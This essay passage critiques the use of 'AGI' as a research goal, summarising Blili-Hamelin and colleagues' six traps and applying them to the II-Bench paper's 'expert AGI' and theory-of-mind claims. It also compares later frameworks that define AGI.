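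Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, go further and object to the goal itself. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word for different goals and don't notice.
- **Bad science:** vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- **Presumed neutrality:** researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
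- **Goal lottery:** luck and incentives, such as the rewards for topping a leaderboard, decide which goals researchers pursue.
- **Generality debt:** the promise of a general tool becomes a reason to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion:** affected communities and other disciplines have little say in the goals.

The first two fit the II-Bench claim well. One of their examples of bad science also closely resembles the claim about theory of mind. Researchers had reported that a model could link objects in a picture with their wider context and called this evidence of "imagination", without asking whether it resembled human imagination. Calling the right choice among six interpretations of a cartoon "theory of mind" is similar.

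Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their position, that AGI should be better defined rather than abandoned. They cite Morris and colleagues as a careful attempt at a definition and admit that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop it, because they think a single unifying goal conflicts with having many specific ones and the word now carries too much hype for careful definitions to contain. If the field must have one overall goal, they would make it the benefit of human beings.

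Two later frameworks partly address the vagueness of "expert AGI". Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues agree that vagueness about AGI has done harm, and both replace it with lists that other people can check and dispute. They haven't reached a consensus, since one framework gives theory of mind 2 points in 100 and the other gives it no number. But readers can now see exactly where the two differ, which they couldn't do when an abstract mentioned "expert AGI" without defining it.

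Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are more persuasive about individual papers than about the whole field. A company that plans years ahead may have some use for a broad target. The II-Bench team had no use for one, because deleting the words "expert AGI" from the paper would change none of its experiments. They could have taken a more specific goal from their own results, which was to build a model that interprets illustrations as well as it interprets memes. On illustrations, Qwen-VL-MAX trailed the average person by 25 points.
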